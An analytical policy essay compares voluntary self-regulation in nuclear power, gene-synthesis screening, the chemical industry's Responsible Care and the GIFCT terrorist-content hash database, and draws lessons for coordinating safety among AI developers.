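| | Nuclear power | Gene synthesis | Chemicals | Online platforms |
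|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | A journalist's order of smallpox DNA, 2006 | Bhopal disaster, 1984, and falling public trust | Terrorist propaganda and pressure from governments, 2015 |
| Time to agreement | About 9 months | About 3½ years | Almost 5 years | About a year |
| Means of checking | Regular inspections by peers | Left to each company | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | None open to outsiders |
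| Sanction | Peer pressure, insurance, and a regulator that can close a plant | Lost customers, at most | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | No fines; threat of legislation |
| Measured result | Reactors' running time rose from about 60% to over 90% | 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised test orders in 2023 | No faster fall in pollution; fewer accidents | Counts of fingerprints, no error rate |

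### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A 1979 paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, mentions a June 28 press release on how the industry's planned Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would cooperate with the regulator. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, reported in October, and American operators formally established INPO in December. INPO's *Our History* describes this as a response to the commission's recommendations, but work on the institute had begun before the commission reported.

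INPO's main tool is the peer review. About every two years, a team of its staff and engineers from other power companies visits a plant, watches the operators at work, examines equipment and records, and compares what it finds with best practice elsewhere. It then gives the plant a grade, which INPO shares with the chief executives of the other operators but not with the public. Plants must also renew the accreditation of their training programmes every four years, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*.

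Accounts differ on why this works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the chief executives' involvement and the harsh but private reviews, and plays down federal authority and penalties. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, give more weight to the regulator. They draw on Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO had shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered it to shut down.

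The two accounts are compatible. INPO rarely needed the regulator, but an executive who ignored a bad grade knew that the regulator might act on it. Secrecy also makes reviews more useful, because staff can admit mistakes to visiting engineers without making them public. But secrecy only works if someone with power eventually learns about a plant that refuses to improve.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. American operators insure their plants largely through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company they own. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* traces this kind of mutual cover to NEIL's forerunner in 1973. NEIL takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor review can cost an operator money even if nothing goes wrong. Federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at any one plant causes more damage than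 that plant's own liability insurance covers. The title of the main history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this situation almost literally. Even careful operators can end up paying for an accident at another company's plant, so they have a strong reason to want careless operators inspected.

A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010, the figure had been above 90% for three years. A plant that runs 90% of the time produces 50% more electricity than one that runs 60% of the time, so INPO's advice also made its members richer. In the terms of the two-company games, much of the benefit was a private gain. The figure measures reliability, which is related to safety but not the same. It also cannot show how much INPO contributed to the improvement, because every American operator belonged to INPO and the NRC tightened its rules in the same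 period. Rees nevertheless judged the industry's self-regulation a success.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American inquiry considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that the inquiry's co-chair, Bill Reilly, wanted "an INPO-like facility very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", possibly with evaluations sent to both insurers and the government. He evidently did not think peer review alone would be enough.

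### Gene synthesis and the cheaper standard

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A scientist enters a genetic sequence on a website and receives the DNA by post. In 2006, a reporter from The Guardian had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report by the American biology consortium EBRC. The fragment was harmless by itself, but a skilled person might use such pieces to rebuild a virus.

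Some suppliers were already taking precautions. Blue Heron Biotechnology, near Seattle, had begun screening orders after the anthrax letters of 2001. Its software compared each order with the DNA of known pathogens. When it found a close match, an expert assessed the sequence, the customer and the intended use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* describes how this practice became an industry standard after several false starts. In the summer of 2006, seven companies formed a consortium, which worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In 2007, five German companies formed a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code of conduct.

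In mid-2009, the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed having a computer check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, without needing an expert. The companies would update the list often. This would have saved time and salaries, but it would have missed dangerous sequences not yet on the list and provided no way to judge an ambiguous match.

Other companies resisted because the proposal was weaker than what many of them already did, and its supporters backed off by September. Several suppliers were already using experts, which probably mattered a great deal, because otherwise the automated list would have looked like progress. The IASB also had a written alternative ready.

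The IASB finished its code in November 2009, but Blue Heron and GENEART refused to sign because it left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. Two weeks later, they joined DNA2.0 and two other firms in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its own protocol. The five founders estimated that they held about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009).

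Under the IGSC's protocol, members screen every gene order in full against international databanks, and a human expert still examines any sequence associated with disease. Members must refuse orders for a complete virus or working toxin on the American government's list of dangerous agents, report suspicious customers to the police, and keep records for eight years. The protocol was almost the same in substance as the IASB's code, so the smaller companies had largely won the argument about what to do. But they had lost control over how the rules would develop, because the large companies had written their protocol in secret and only members could change it.

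The American government's draft guidance, also published in November 2009, nearly undid some of this progress. It recommended a method that flagged an order only if it resembled an agent on the official list more closely than anything else. That method would have missed the SARS virus, which was not on the list. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies that preferred cheap screening would adopt the government's method, and that competition would then push the others to weaken their screening too. The IGSC kept its own protocol and updated it in 2017.

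### What DNA screening leaves out

The protocol binds only the companies that join. Members held about 80% of capacity, but the five founders were only about a tenth of the roughly 50 suppliers in 2010. A customer refused by one company can try another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that most countries do not require any screening. Even in the United States, NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from a congressional commission on biotechnology, found that both the government's guidance and the industry's protocol were still voluntary. No law specified what a supplier had to do about a worrying order.

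The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that screening can deter attackers even if only about 80% of suppliers do it, as long as nobody knows which ones don't. If an attacker needs DNA from three suppliers and picks them at random, the chance that none of the three screens is less than 1% (0.2³). But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them. This conflicts with the IASB's plan to reward careful companies with a public seal of approval, because the seal would help attackers as well as honest customers work out which suppliers screen.

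The American guidance also left out short single strands of DNA, which a laboratory can join into longer ones, and benchtop machines that let customers make their own DNA. A capable government or terrorist group could avoid commercial suppliers. Price competition also makes screening harder to sustain, as the Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* points out. If screening costs $5 an order, for example, it adds 1% to the price of a $500 gene but 10% to the price of a $50 one.

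Nobody can count the attacks that screening DNA orders has prevented. Blue Heron's system had detected many pathogenic sequences by 2010, but staff had yet to find a customer with malicious intent. Test orders are more informative. The IASB considered sending its members fake orders to test whether they noticed. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A company can follow a common protocol and still fail to catch a buyer who makes a modest effort to evade it.

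### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

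The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. It required companies to carry out certain activities but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. Penalties were not tougher partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

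King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using reports that federal law had required factories to file since 1987. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the facilities.

To compare companies fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They counted a company as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

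At company level, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' by 0.045 of a standard deviation a year, a statistically significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, but this test relied on companies joining or leaving the programme, and few did so after 1990. They concluded that the programme had not sped up members' progress, but were more cautious about whether it had slowed that progress.

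In the same study, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began in 1989, while members' rose by less than 2. One possible explanation is that the programme drew campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox attribute the failure to opportunism. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join, possibly because membership offered them some protection from critics and lawsuits. Members could then adopt the codes on paper and make little effort, since nobody checked. King and Lenox compare the programme to a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. They also note that the industry was defending its reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, later found that Responsible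 Care did help its members in this respect, since an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began.

The study has weaknesses. Its models explain only a small part of the variation in companies' progress, and members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly in 1990. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data up to 2001 and a method designed to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

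The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if companies mainly adopted practices that saved them money. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from ordinary emissions falls on other people.

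The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, partly in response to King and Lenox's work. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. This suggests that the lack of checking was not the only problem. Auditors certify a management system by confirming that a company has procedures, and the likely reason for these results is that even excellent procedures don't necessarily reduce emissions. The White House accord on AI also calls for auditors to assess each company's own controls, so it could have the same weakness.

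### A shared database of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube each kept removing terrorist videos that the others had already found. After the 2015 Paris attacks, European governments pressed the companies to act faster, and that December the European Commission brought them together with officials in a forum. A year later, the four companies announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of such videos.

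When a company finds a terrorist video, its software converts the video into a short string of characters, called a hash, and adds the hash to the database. The other members check their own users' uploads against it. The companies don't need to exchange the video, and a hash designed for this purpose can still match if someone has slightly altered the file. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove what it finds. Members of the Frontier Model Forum similarly share jailbreaks with each other and decide for themselves how to respond.

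In 2017, the companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the database. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Facebook reported that it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them, but the rest, about one in five, got through at least briefly. Users kept altering the video, and Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions. Later that year, under pressure from the governments that had joined New Zealand's call for action, the members agreed to turn GIFCT into an independent organisation with its own staff. In 2021, the European Union passed a law that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

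Civil liberties groups object that outsiders cannot inspect the database. A hash does not show the original image or video, and publishing the original files would spread the propaganda. Without those files, outsiders cannot tell how often members have labelled news reports, satire or evidence of war crimes as terrorism. By 2019, the database held more than 200,000 hashes, so an error rate of 1% would mean more than 2,000 wrongly labelled images and videos. One company's error can spread to all the others. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in 2020, because they give a few large companies joint power over speech with little accountability.

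The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has published the number of hashes in its shared database, which shows that companies use the database but not how much terrorist content it stops. An independent reviewer could examine a confidential random sample of the hashed files and publish the error rate without releasing the files. The same approach would suit the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings.

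### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than a nuclear reactor. An INPO team can return to the same plant for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model before an evaluator finishes reviewing it. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that length grows almost fivefold in nine months, the time nuclear operators took to establish INPO. This speed is a reason to prefer voluntary rules, which companies can revise quickly. American officials gave the same reason for not regulating gene synthesis in 2009. They planned to test voluntary guidelines for a few years, but the guidelines were still voluntary 15 years later.

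The small number of leading AI developers should make agreement easier, as it did for the five companies that founded the IGSC, but they are rivals and are based in different countries, which makes it harder. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so one operator lost little by helping another. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff. The NRC also regulates every American reactor, while developers in China can release capable models without joining an American scheme. Gene synthesis is the closer comparison in this respect, because a single supplier that does not screen orders can weaken everyone else's precautions.

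AI developers also lack settled tests. Power companies can measure how often a reactor shuts down, and a DNA supplier can compare an order with the genomes of known pathogens. Both methods miss things, but people in those industries broadly agree on what they measure. AI evaluators still disagree about whether a high score on a virology test means that a model would help an attacker. As Mengesha noted, developers also have no shared vocabulary for failures that spread between domains. Nuclear regulators have a standard scale for classifying accidents, so they can warn one another without having to define their terms first.

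King and Lenox could detect the failure of Responsible Care only because federal law made every large factory publish its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. The chemical industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the years they studied. If the association had published only its members' totals, it could have presented their share of that fall as proof that the programme worked. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. No public record comparable to the emissions data exists for break-ins or failed safeguards involving AI models.
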